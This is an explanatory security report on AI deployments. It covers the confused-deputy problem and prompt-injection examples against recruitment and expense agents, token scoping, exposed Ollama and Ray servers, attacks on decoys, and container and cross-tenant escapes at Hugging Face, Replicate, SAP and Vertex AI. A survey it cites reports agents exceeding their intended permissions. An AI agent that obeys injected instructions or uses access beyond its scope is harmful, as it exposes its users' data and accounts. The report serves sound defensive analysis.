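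Computer scientists call this kind of problem a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) traces the name to an incident at a company that rented out time on its computers. Users of the company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, could name a file for it to save debugging information in. The compiler also had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the debugging file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

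The operating system had checked that the compiler could write to the billing file, but nobody had checked the user, who lacked that permission. The compiler had one set of permissions from the company and another from the user, and no way to specify which set it was using. Hardy's solution was to attach permission to each file reference. The user would give the compiler a reference that both identified a file and authorized writing to it. Someone without access to the billing file would have no such reference to give.

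An attacker can give an AI agent a request by writing it in an email. This is a form of prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a model will read so that it follows them instead of, or as well as, its user's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so.

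David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against treating prompt injection like the SQL injection that affected LiteLLM. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one piece of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the untrusted part or training the model to give it less weight. But David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

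If developers cannot reliably prevent the confusion, they have to limit what a confused agent can do. David C recommends assuming that an attacker could use any tool the agent has, and enforcing restrictions in ordinary software rather than relying on the model's judgment. One rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Under this rule, an assistant that had just read a stranger's email could no longer open the company's files, although many people want an assistant that can do both. A company can relax the rule by having a person approve sensitive actions, but someone who approves fifty requests a day may stop reading them.

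A stolen token and one misused through prompt injection therefore require different responses. A thief usually works from another computer, so logs may show an unfamiliar address, and revoking the token ends the access. With prompt injection, the request comes from the right application at its usual address. If the company replaces the token, the new one carries the same permissions, and the next malicious email can exploit them again. Only narrower permissions, checks on the agent's actions or tighter control over what it reads will help.

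### An expense agent with two kinds of token

Suppose an employee uses an agent to file expense claims. The agent reads receipts that arrive by email, fills in the amount and date, and submits a claim to the company's expense system.

In the first version, the employee approves access once, and the agent's supplier receives a standing token to read the whole mailbox and send email from it. In the second, a mail rule moves receipts into one folder, and the company's own systems issue the agent a token for each run. Each token lasts an hour and gives read-only access to that folder alone. A separate permission lets the agent create draft claims.

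| What an attacker could reach | Standing token for the whole mailbox | One-hour token for the receipts folder |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Every message, including old contracts, salary details and passwords that colleagues have sent | Receipts, with names, hotels, travel dates and partial card numbers |
| Other accounts | Any service that resets a password by email alone | None, unless a reset message lands in the folder |
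| Email in the employee's name | Yes, to colleagues, customers or the attacker | No |
| Time available after a theft | Until someone revokes the token | At most an hour |
| Expense system, through a malicious receipt | A false claim | A false draft claim |

An attacker can use the standing token without stealing it. The attacker could send an email with instructions for the agent to find the latest message from the payroll department and forward it to an outside address. If the agent complied, the token would let it do both. With the second token, the agent could neither read the payroll message nor send an email.

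The narrow token doesn't prevent every attack. If the mail rule accepts any message with "receipt" in the subject line, a stranger can still send the agent text and perhaps persuade it to draft an expense claim for a dinner that never happened. Replacing the token wouldn't fix this, but a finance employee who compares the draft with a card statement would probably notice the false claim.

In the second design, the supplier must not also hold a refresh token, because a thief could use it to get new one-hour tokens indefinitely. Many email services can grant access only to an entire mailbox. In that case, the company can have receipts sent to a separate mailbox or use a small program that passes only a single folder on to the supplier.

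### Counts of accounts and unused permissions

Companies have far more accounts for software than for people, but estimates of the ratio vary widely. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) puts the average at 109 machine identities for every human, 79 of which are AI agents. Palo Alto Networks, which sells identity security, based these figures on a survey of 2,930 security decision-makers. Veza, which sells similar products, gives a ratio of 17 to one, based on its customers' systems.

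Part of the gap may come from what each company counted, since a certificate, an API key and an agent can all qualify as identities. The figure of 79 agents per person is hard to take literally, because it would give a company with 10,000 employees 790,000 agents. Respondents may have counted very small automations as agents, or a few very large answers may have raised the average.

Tenable has described its 52% figure for excess permissions in two ways. Its report *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) states that 52% of non-human identities have critical excess permissions, compared with 37% of human ones. In Information Security Buzz, however, a Tenable marketing manager says that 52% of organizations have such non-human identities. This would be a much weaker finding, because an organization would count if it had just one. Tenable sells cloud security software and drew on data from the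 environments it monitors.

Tenable also found that 73% of the roles for SageMaker, Amazon's service for building models, were inactive, as were 70% of the roles for agents on Bedrock. An attacker who gets into the account may be able to use these roles, and the owner can usually delete them without disrupting work.

Workers left 96% of their permissions unused over 90 days, according to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), which analysed 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Oso sells software for managing permissions, and its research partner, Cyera, sells data security. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) explains that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the period, so the 96% figure largely reflects people who never opened an application. Active workers used 17% of their permissions, which is a better measure of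 how badly the permissions fitted the work.

This study covered people, so its findings apply to agents only if they receive their users' permissions, as Oso expects most to do by default. That practice is common but far from universal. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry group, 31% of organizations let agents operate under human identities, 43% ran them on shared service accounts, and more than half used workload identities, which are accounts for software. Some organizations used more than one method.

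### Whether agents repeat the cloud's mistakes faster

Many security specialists believe that companies are repeating with agents the permission mistakes they made in the cloud, only faster. Security Point Break's *AI is Recreating Cloud's Identity Mess in Months, Not Years* (2026) collects this argument from speakers at a security conference. Sriram Santhanam of the security company Human Managed said that cloud computing took about ten years to reach 40% of enterprises and generative AI took two. Most of the other speakers also worked for security vendors, including Okta, CrowdStrike and Oasis Security.

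There is good evidence that companies are repeating the mistakes. The companies' own accounts show that the Drift and Vercel incidents both involved long-lived credentials with broad access, so this finding doesn't depend on a vendor's survey. Standing access also remains normal. Respondents to a Palo Alto Networks survey said that only 39% of privileged access was temporary or granted when needed. Of these respondents, 51% included resetting passwords or replacing credentials in their procedures for responding to an attack, but only 41% included revoking tokens, keys or certificates. A company that resets an employee's password may leave an attacker's token working.

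The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of surveyed organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey. If the answers are accurate, many organizations gave agents more access than they meant to.

The evidence that the problem is growing faster than it did in the early cloud is weaker, and rests mainly on adoption rates and vendors' experience. Santhanam's comparison concerns how quickly companies adopted the technology, which doesn't show that each agent has worse permissions than an early cloud account had. The adoption figures also differ. Okta's Sandeep Kumbhat cited one source in which 51% of organizations were deploying agents and another in which 91% were using them. None of these figures measures excess permissions over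 time, either for agents or for the early cloud.

Vendors also argue that agents make unused permissions more dangerous because software can use them quickly. Oso contrasts a team that, over 90 days, opens 9% of the records it can reach with an agent that could open all of them in seconds, but says the comparison is only an illustration. Attackers can already work at close to that speed without an agent, as the three-minute export at Cloudflare showed. Prompt injection is a better reason to expect new security failures, since it could let an outsider use permissions an employee had forgotten about, without stealing a password or token.

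## AI services open to the internet without a login

If a service accepts requests from anyone, an attacker does not need to steal a token or trick an agent. Many AI tools have no login because their developers meant them to run on one computer or a trusted network. They become public when somebody connects them to the internet without adding a login.

Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally, shows how this happens. By default, it accepts requests only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to refer to itself, so no other machine can connect. Suppose a developer installs it on a rented server and wants to use the model from a laptop. The developer changes one setting to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on all of the server's network addresses, including its public one. If the server's firewall still blocks the laptop, the quickest fix is a rule that admits connections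 from anywhere. That rule also lets every other computer on the internet use the model.

*Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the same setting on many internet-exposed servers running ComfyUI, a program for generating images. Of the servers that disclosed their system details to strangers, 41% were set to listen on every address and required no login.

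### What strangers can do with an open Ollama server

Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can run its models at the owner's expense and copy models the owner has customized, according to *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) from LeakIX, which scans the internet for exposed systems. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, an analysis from the newsletter Insecure Stack, notes that strangers can also delete models, fill the disk with new ones or create a model with their own standing instructions. In the newsletter's test on a private server, a delete request sent without any credential removed a model.

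The missing login also makes other flaws easier to exploit. A flaw from 2024, CVE-2024-37032, lets an attacker write files to the server and then run commands on it with full administrator rights. Normally, the attacker would have to get past a login first. LeakIX found 12,269 open servers in February 2026, and about 1,000 of them still ran versions with this flaw.

Users have been asking Ollama's developers to add a login since October 2023. In September 2024, a contributor submitted working code for one, but Ollama's founder turned it down and recommended putting a proxy in front of the program. A proxy receives each request and can check a password before passing it on. The founder explained that organizations use many different login systems, which existing proxies already support. This makes sense for a company with system administrators. LeakIX agrees that proxies work but argues that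 most people who follow Ollama's quick-start instructions will never set one up.

### The dispute over Ray

Ray is a framework for spreading work, such as training a model, across a cluster of machines. For years, anyone who could reach its job interface could run programs on the cluster, because Ray had no login.

In November 2023, security researchers published Ray's missing login as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, along with four other flaws. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10 in its entry *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) but marks it as disputed. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, had fixed the other four flaws, but argued in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that the missing login was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug".

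Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users submit, so anyone allowed to contact the cluster is already allowed to run code on it and gains nothing by exploiting a flaw. In its view, users had to protect the cluster by keeping untrusted machines from reaching it. Anyscale also worried that users would rely on a built-in login instead of securing their networks. It acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add a login later as an extra layer of defence.

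eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability* quotes a reply from Neil Carpenter of the security company Orca. Even without a login, Carpenter argued, Ray could have blocked connections from outside its immediate network by default. This answers Anyscale's worry about false confidence, because a network block is the protection Anyscale itself recommended.

Both sides agreed that a Ray cluster should never be open to the internet, but they disagreed about whether the software should protect users who open it by mistake. Because Anyscale did not regard the missing login as a flaw, it released no fix at the time, so keeping Ray up to date did not make a company any less exposed.

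### The Ray attacks of 2024 and 2025

In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting Ray's lack of a login to take over clusters since late 2023. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay and found thousands of compromised servers on which attackers had mined cryptocurrency and stolen passwords and keys.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers. Oligo discovered it in November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024. The attackers sent jobs to Ray servers across the internet, instructing each one to contact an address they controlled, so they could tell which servers would run a stranger's code.

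The attackers then submitted jobs that counted the cluster's processors and requested 60% of them for mining, probably to avoid slowing legitimate work enough for the owner to notice. They used Ray's scheduling feature to start their software on every machine in the cluster. When a job failed, they read the error message in Ray's public job history and corrected the code. Comments in the code suggest that a language model wrote much of it. The attackers also shut down rival miners, hid their GPU use from Ray's usage figures and used captured clusters to search for new victims.

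The attackers stored their software on GitLab, a code-hosting site, and compromised machines checked it for updates every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on November 5. The attackers moved to GitHub five days later, and when GitHub blocked them on November 17, they opened a new account within two hours.

In this campaign, the attackers captured one cluster of more than a thousand machines, which would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. They also took a password that gave full control of a live application's database. On another server, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets within the attackers' reach, though they do not show that anyone copied it. Oligo sells protection against attacks of this kind, but it could observe these attacks directly in the clusters' job histories and logs.

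Lumelsky and Elbaz used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to count more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, up from the few thousand they had seen in early 2024. The new count includes decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised, so it is a poor guide to how many real clusters attackers could take over. Hou and colleagues found 365 entries in April 2025, but they searched for Ray Serve, the part of Ray that serves models, so the two counts measure different things.

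### How many Ollama servers are open

Published counts of open Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to 175,000. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted.

Cisco's security researchers searched Shodan in September 2025 for servers that used Ollama's standard port and whose responses identified them as Ollama. They found 1,139 and sent each one a simple test question. Of these, 214 (18.8%) had a running model that answered. The others accepted requests without a login but had no model ready to use.

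*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that a Shodan search in April 2026 found over 25,000 Ollama servers. The newsletter calls this a 22-fold increase over Cisco's figure and says the query was the same. But the new search used Shodan's own product label for Ollama, while Cisco's published example looked for the name on one particular port. Shodan had also become better at recognizing Ollama, as the newsletter acknowledges. The Stack reports that the security company Trend Micro had already found more than 10,000 Ollama servers without a login in the first half of 2025, before Cisco's search. Cisco's figure was therefore probably far too low, and most of the apparent growth may not be real.

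*Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelOne's research team SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, has the largest count, with 175,108 different Ollama hosts recorded in 130 countries over 293 days. The total is cumulative, so a home computer that was online for one afternoon counts as much as a server that ran throughout, and a machine whose internet address changed may be counted more than once. About 23,000 hosts appeared regularly and accounted for most of the activity, while 36% of all hosts appeared only once.

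Hou and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine similar to Shodan, and found 320,102 entries for 15 AI programs as of April 20, 2025, including 155,423 for Ollama. They sent requests to every Ollama entry, and 14.69% responded. The figure of over 35% in the paper's abstract comes from an early sample of 877 entries. More than half of the responses in that sample were generic replies with no information about Ollama, and without them the rate fell to about 15%. FOFA's entries also aren't all separate machines. Thousands of entries across the AI programs belonged to a single domain that used two internet addresses.

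Most of the responses revealed only minor information, such as the version number. Requests to generate text succeeded on 0.19% of entries, or about 300. The true rate may be higher, because Ollama generates text only when the request names a model installed on that server, and a standard test request could easily name one that isn't.

The security company Intruder instead searched public records of website security certificates for names beginning with words such as "ai" or "llm" (Marr, *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*). The search found about two million hosts, including more than 5,200 Ollama servers. Intruder sent "Hello" to those that listed a model, and 1,652 answered, which Marr reports as 31%. The Hacker News (2026) published the findings in May.

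Marr compares this with Cisco's 18% and concludes that the problem is growing, but the two samples are too different to support that conclusion. Intruder looked for servers with AI-related names, which suggest that the owners intended to use them, and sent its message only to servers that listed a model. Cisco's percentage included servers with no model.

| Study | Date | Ollama servers counted | What responded |
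|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 155,423 search-engine entries | 22,831 gave some response |
| The Stack, on Trend Micro's count | First half of 2025 | More than 10,000 without a login | Not reported |
| Cisco | September 2025 | 1,139 on the standard port | 214 answered a test question |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days of scanning | 175,108 in total | About 23,000 appeared regularly |
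| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 without a login | All, by definition |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | 8–12% of a sample of 254 had a model loaded |
| Marr | 2026 | More than 5,200 with AI-related names | 1,652 answered "Hello" |

The most comparable figures are for Ollama servers reachable at a given time or over a long period: 22,831, about 23,000, 12,269 and over 25,000. The researchers used different methods, so some of the agreement may be coincidence. Still, the figures suggest that between 10,000 and 30,000 servers are usually open, and they give little support to the idea that the number has grown sharply.

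SentinelLABS also reports that more than 48% of the hosts it saw advertised the ability to use tools, and considers these the most serious risk. But this is weak evidence that a server can do anything beyond writing text. In Ollama, it means only that the model can write requests for tools. A separate application carries them out, and a stranger who contacts Ollama directly may not reach it. The 48% may therefore include servers that would suit an agent but have no access to a company's files or accounts.

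### What attackers did to decoy servers

Researchers put decoy servers online and record what happens to them, because a count of open servers doesn't show whether anyone is attacking them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes one such experiment, which eSecurity Planet covered in *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (September 2026). The decoys ran the gateway LiteLLM, Ollama, the document database ChromaDB and several programs for building agents, including LangChain, Flowise and Langflow.

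Most of the attackers Wiz describes wanted computing power for mining or access to paid models. Some attackers used LiteLLM's flawed connection test for MCP tools to install a miner. Their program then returned a valid reply, so the test appeared to succeed, and deleted its files while the miner kept running in memory. Others read the gateway's master key from the running program's memory, which required knowledge of LiteLLM's code. Where a decoy still had the default master key, attackers asked it to name the model behind it. Wiz thinks this helped them decide whether to steal the key, use the model for free or move on.

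Attackers also sent prompts to agents without being able to see the replies. Each prompt apparently told the agent to run a command that would contact an address the attackers controlled. If the agent contacted it, the attackers knew it could run commands for them, and they sent further instructions that installed another miner. Wiz did not capture the prompts and inferred their content from the commands that ran. This is the simplest form of prompt injection, since the attackers could write to the agent directly without having to hide instructions in an email.

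Wiz identified few of the attackers. It notes that other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine two of the flaws affecting LiteLLM, but it does not attribute any attack on its decoys to Qilin. It also does not say how many decoys or attacks there were, so the study is better evidence of how attackers work than of how often they succeed.

Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* reports that the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions on its decoy servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Despite the headline, the experts quoted described the activity as reconnaissance, in which attackers look for targets without necessarily harming them. Techzine reports 35,000 sessions, or 972 a day, in the decoy study that uncovered the Bizarre Bazaar resale operation. One attacker's program can produce thousands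 of sessions, so these figures do not show how many attackers there were.

Zenity spread decoy servers across several cloud providers and regions to distinguish internet-wide scanning from targeted attacks, according to Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You*. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers used the decoys to attack other organizations. The owner of an open server may therefore have to explain attacks launched from it, even if it holds nothing valuable.

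The best evidence of real owners' losses, which decoys cannot measure, comes from the Ray campaigns, where investigators saw miners and stolen credentials on real clusters. For other programs, the public evidence is more scattered. Marr found private conversations open to anyone, and chatbots that displayed their owners' provider keys. At least 518 of the models Marr found on open Ollama servers passed requests on to well-known commercial models, so strangers could use those models through the owner's access. Hou and colleagues found that the public history of a real ComfyUI installation contained code for taking remote control of a server. Somebody had evidently attacked the installation, though an error message in the same record suggests that at least part of the attempt failed.

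These cases show that harm occurs, but most open Ollama servers may never have had anything worse happen than strangers using the model for free. If a server runs a small public model and isn't connected to anything else, its owner has little to lose except electricity and computing time.

### Open databases and storage buckets

Companies made similar mistakes with databases in the cloud. MongoDB, a popular database program, originally accepted connections from any address and required no login, so anyone who could find a database could delete its contents. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 open MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, according to LeakIX.

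MongoDB's developers had already begun shipping some versions with a safer network setting, and in late 2017 they extended it to all new versions. By default, a new installation now accepts connections only from its own machine, as Ollama does, but owners who run MongoDB themselves still have to turn on the login. In July 2020, an attacker left ransom notes on about 22,900 databases that were still open. Some owners were running old versions, and others had changed the new setting so that their applications could connect. The total was similar to the earlier one, but MongoDB had many more users by 2020, so the safer default may still have helped.

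Since version 3.2, released in 2016, Redis, another database program, has refused connections from other machines unless the owner explicitly allows them. Elasticsearch, a search program whose users also suffered thefts and ransom attacks, turned on its security features by default in version 8.0.

Amazon's storage folders, called buckets, are a closer parallel to Ollama because they have always been private by default. Owners made them public by changing a setting, often without understanding whom they were letting in. In June 2017, a security researcher found records on about 198 million American voters in a bucket that a political data company, Deep Root Analytics, had left open. In 2018, Amazon added a control that blocks public access to all of a customer's buckets, whatever their individual settings. Since April 2023, every new bucket has had this block on by default. To make a new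 bucket public, its owner now has to remove the block and also grant access, so one careless change no longer exposes the data.

Ollama's default address is as safe as MongoDB's, but Ollama has no equivalent second step, so a single change removes the protection. LeakIX notes that the program gives no warning of this.

### The case for safer defaults

Two AI programs provide some evidence that default settings affect how many services are left open. Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often install alongside Ollama, normally asks users to create an account. Marr found that only 24 of more than 12,000 copies on the internet had no login, or about 0.2%, compared with 31% for Ollama. Hou and colleagues got responses from 0.02% of Open WebUI entries and nearly 15% of Ollama entries. The comparison is imperfect because the programs do different jobs, but many of the same people run both,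 so it is hard to attribute the difference to careless users.

Anyscale's concern about false confidence is still partly valid. LiteLLM has a login, but some owners never replaced its default master key. To be safe by default, software therefore has to generate a different secret for each installation.

Ray now requires a login by default in some cases. Version 2.52 introduced an optional login based on a token that all of a cluster's users and machines share. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, classified making the login optional as a vulnerability in its own right, with a severity of 9.3. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on by default for single-machine clusters and creates a token automatically when a program starts one from its own code. If an administrator starts a cluster by hand without a token, Ray gives a warning but still leaves the cluster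 open. Version 2.61 extends the default to clusters of several machines.

Even with a login token, it is not safe to put a Ray cluster directly on the internet. The token never expires and Ray sends it unencrypted by default, so anyone who intercepts it can keep using it. Ray's documentation still recommends a private network, as Anyscale did in 2023. Requiring the token protects owners who wrongly believe their network is private.

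Ollama's developers have been under less pressure to change than MongoDB's were, because owners whose databases were deleted soon noticed and could complain publicly. People who use someone else's model for free have reason to avoid being noticed, as do cryptocurrency miners who take only 60% of a cluster. Even if Ollama began requiring a login, servers already online would stay open until their owners updated them, and about one in twelve of the servers LeakIX found still lacked a fix from 2024.

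## Separation between workloads, customers and internal networks

An attacker who gets in through an open server or a flawed gateway controls only one program at first. Segmentation determines how far the attacker can go from there. In AI systems, the main boundaries are between containers on one machine, between customers of a shared platform, and between the machines where researchers train models and the systems that hold live data.

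### Containers on the same machine

A virtual machine has its own operating system, and software called a hypervisor separates it from other virtual machines on the same computer. Containers share one operating system. Its core, the Linux kernel, normally limits the programs in each container to that container's files, processes and network connections. Containers therefore start quickly and use fewer resources, but their separation depends on the kernel and on the access administrators give each container.

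The attackers who broke into the Kestra workflow tool in 2026 could read other containers' settings through the Docker socket, so they did not have to break the kernel's isolation between containers. Kestra's container had access to the socket, which is common for tools that start a new container for each task. Docker has full rights over the machine and carries out commands from any program that can reach its socket. Microsoft found that the attackers later ran a script to collect more data and saved the output in Kestra's storage, which left fewer files on the machine for defenders to find.

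This was a real attack, and exposing the other containers required no flaw in Docker or Linux. The owner could have protected them by not giving Kestra access to the Docker socket or by running Kestra on a separate machine.

AI workloads also need a privileged program that most other containers don't need. Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the computing for AI models, and programs use them through a driver in the host's operating system. Because a container has no kernel of its own, software on the host has to connect it to the driver. For NVIDIA's GPUs, that software is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which makes the GPU and its driver files available inside each container as it starts. The toolkit does this with administrator rights, before the restrictions on the container are fully in force. It also handles files that came with the container, which a stranger may have written.

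Wiz researchers wanted to find out whether customers who shared a GPU could read each other's data from it. They put that question aside when they saw how many opportunities the NVIDIA Container Toolkit offered an attacker. In September 2024, they reported CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the toolkit that let an attacker take over the host from a container.

The toolkit looked in one of the container's folders for driver files, checked that they were inside the container, and then attached them one by one to another folder. Wiz built a container in which attaching the first item changed the original folder, so that the second item, an ordinary file during the check, became a link to the top of the host's file system. The toolkit followed the link, which let the container read every file on the host. The container could not change those files, but Linux still allowed it to send commands through the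 Docker socket, which Wiz used to start a new container with full control of the machine.

NVIDIA released a fix within a month, but it was incomplete, and version 1.17.4 later closed the gap, according to Wiz.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a simpler flaw, CVE-2025-23266. One of the toolkit's helper programs ran as administrator on the host but took its environment variables from the container. On Linux, one such variable can make a program load extra code when it starts. Wiz used three lines of instructions to build a container that set this variable to point to a file inside it. The helper then ran that file with full rights over the host. NVIDIA published a fix on July 15, 2025. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), shows that CISA had noted no exploitation three days later, but this doesn't rule out later attacks.

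A company can be vulnerable to both flaws without any server open to the internet, because the attack arrives inside a container image that an employee might download or a customer might upload. Wiz therefore advises companies to back up containers with a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Google's gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the kernel, did not stop the 2024 attack from reaching the host's files, because it supported the same toolkit. But taking over the host from a gVisor container was harder, and the attack needed changes to work on some versions of Linux.

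### Customers of a shared platform

A platform that hosts customers' models routinely runs containers from strangers. Many such platforms use Kubernetes, a program that manages containers across a cluster of machines. Keeping customers separate then depends on the containers, the network rules between them and the permissions of each container's account. An attacker can run code on the platform by signing up as a customer and uploading a model, since models often come with code or in a file format that can run code when it loads.

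Wiz researchers demonstrated flaws in three of these platforms and published the results in 2024. The companies have since fixed the flaws.

The first was Hugging Face, a site where developers share and try out models. Wiz uploaded a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, altered to run Wiz's commands when it loaded. From inside the model's container, Wiz could reach Amazon's metadata service, the same kind of service that gave Paige Thompson the credentials of Capital One's firewall. It returned the credentials of the machine running the container. Wiz exchanged these for a Kubernetes token, listed the cluster's other containers and read some of its stored secrets. Wiz recommended the newer version of the metadata service, with a limit that stops its replies from travelling the extra network step into a container.

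Wiz then examined Spaces, a Hugging Face service that hosts customers' AI applications. Running applications were well isolated, but the platform also ran customers' instructions while building their applications. The build machine could write to a store of container images shared by many customers, so an attacker could have replaced other customers' applications with malicious versions.

Hugging Face said it had resolved all issues related to the attack and tightened segmentation where models run. It also began using Wiz's products to look for vulnerabilities and unsafe settings. It still accepted pickle, the file format that had let Wiz's model run commands, because many users relied on the format.

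According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, Replicate, which runs models for customers over an API, gave each model's container no Kubernetes account and no easy way out to the host. But the container shared its network connections with a trusted container that passed requests to the model, and Wiz could see the trusted container's unencrypted traffic to a central queue. Wiz did not have the queue's password, so it inserted commands into a connection that the trusted container had already opened.

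The queue held requests from many customers. Wiz tested the attack on a second account of its own to avoid touching customers' data. It diverted a request to its own server, read the prompt and the model's answer, and showed that it could change the answer.

Replicate had known it needed to encrypt this traffic, according to the company's account of the flaw, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke. It thought the containers' network isolation gave it time, but had missed that the two containers shared a network. On February 2, 2024, it removed the network privileges that Wiz had used, and since February 20 it has encrypted all internal traffic from model containers. It found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

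These changes did not protect the queue from an attacker who controlled the host. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how Wiz researchers returned to Replicate, used the 2024 NVIDIA flaw to escape to the host, and found a password for the central database that held the queue. They used the same flaw at DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, to obtain credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which gave them access to models, source code and customers' secrets. The two unrelated companies were both vulnerable because they relied on NVIDIA's toolkit.

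The third platform was SAP AI Core, on which the German software company SAP lets businesses train and run models. *SAPwned* describes how Wiz researchers signed up as an ordinary customer and submitted a training job. SAP placed a proxy beside each job to restrict its network traffic, but the restrictions did not apply to anything running under the proxy's user ID, 1337. SAP did not let customers run jobs as administrator, but it let them use any other user ID. The researchers chose 1337, and their job could then contact other machines on SAP's internal network.

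### Later flaws in Google's Vertex AI

Researchers have since found ways to cross the boundary between customers without escaping from a container. Several of these methods involve Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models, which Google's documentation now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in the Python library for uploading models to Google Cloud. The library first copies the model to a storage bucket. If the developer did not name a bucket, the library generated a name from the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, and the library checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it. An attacker who knew the project ID could therefore create the bucket first, and the developer would then upload the model to the attacker's bucket.

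In Unit 42's test, an automated program took about 1.4 seconds to replace the uploaded model with a malicious one. Google's service collected the model about 2.5 seconds after the upload, by which time the replacement was in place. When the developer deployed it, the malicious model sent an access token to the attacker. With the token, the attacker could read other models in the same Google-managed project, including the full weights of one, and list the tables in the customer's databases.

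According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack worked only if the developer relied on the default bucket name and no bucket with that name already existed, which is common when a new project first uses Vertex AI in a region. Google added a random element to the name in March 2026 and an ownership check in April, but developers had to update the library to get these fixes.

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* disclosed on February 20, 2026 that Vertex AI Experiments, another part of the platform, had also used predictable bucket names, which could let an outsider steal or poison models. Google had fixed that flaw in version 1.133.0 of the software, but Unit 42 found the upload flaw in the later versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0.

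Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* (2026) describes a flaw in Google's hosted notebooks, web pages in which users write and run code. An attacker could create a notebook machine and name someone at another company as its only user. If that person clicked "Open JupyterLab", Google placed their access token on the attacker's machine. Google blocked the usual ways of getting the token, but upgrading the machine reran a startup script that sent a status report, with the token attached, to an address the attacker could set.

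Tenable reported this flaw in November 2025, and Google told Tenable in February 2026 that it had been fixed. The attack required a click, so it was harder to carry out at scale than the attacks on Replicate or SAP. However, the token carried the victim's identity, and Tenable classed the result as a full account takeover.

### Research machines and live data

Companies also need boundaries inside their own networks, which they usually create with firewalls between groups of machines, separate accounts for each environment and logins on internal services. Training clusters are often "flat", meaning each machine can contact all the others.

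Speed is one reason AI training clusters are hard to segment. Developers train a large model by dividing the work among many GPUs, sometimes thousands, which have to exchange results constantly. A delay on one link can hold up the whole cluster, so many clusters use connections that let one machine read and write another's memory directly. This traffic bypasses the operating system, including its firewall. Operators can divide such a network into partitions, but machines training the same model still have to share one.

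The machines also need access to the same files, and a shared file system is the simplest way to provide it. They read the same training data and regularly save copies of the unfinished model so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. Some common file systems, in their basic configuration, accept whatever user number the connecting machine supplies, so an attacker who controls one machine may be able to read every user's files.

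Researchers need broad access because they run new code every day, inspect data and compare earlier versions of models, and administrators cannot easily predict which files each person will need. If a company copies customer records into this environment for training, everyone with access to the cluster may be able to read them.

AI companies publish little about their internal networks, so the clearest evidence comes from platforms that outsiders could test. Once Wiz got its job past SAP's proxy, it found six shared file systems that required no credentials and contained customers' code and training data, in folders labelled by customer. A logging program also revealed its AWS keys to anyone who requested its settings.

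Wiz also found that Tiller, a program for installing software on the cluster, accepted commands without a login. Wiz used it to become the cluster's administrator and could then read the secrets that customers had stored with SAP, including keys to their accounts at Amazon and other providers. Through Tiller, Wiz also found credentials that could have let an attacker alter SAP's own container images.

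SAP had trusted its internal network, and Wiz believes that requiring logins on these services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. SAP fixed the first flaw about three weeks after Wiz reported it in January 2024. Wiz then found two new flaws that let it bypass the fix, and SAP finished the repairs in May. According to Wiz, no customer data was compromised.

Broad permissions can undo the separation even where a network has firewalls. In earlier research on Vertex AI, Unit 42 found that a custom training job could gain access to every data service in the customer's project. Keeping research and live data in separate projects, with no shared accounts, would limit the damage from such a flaw.

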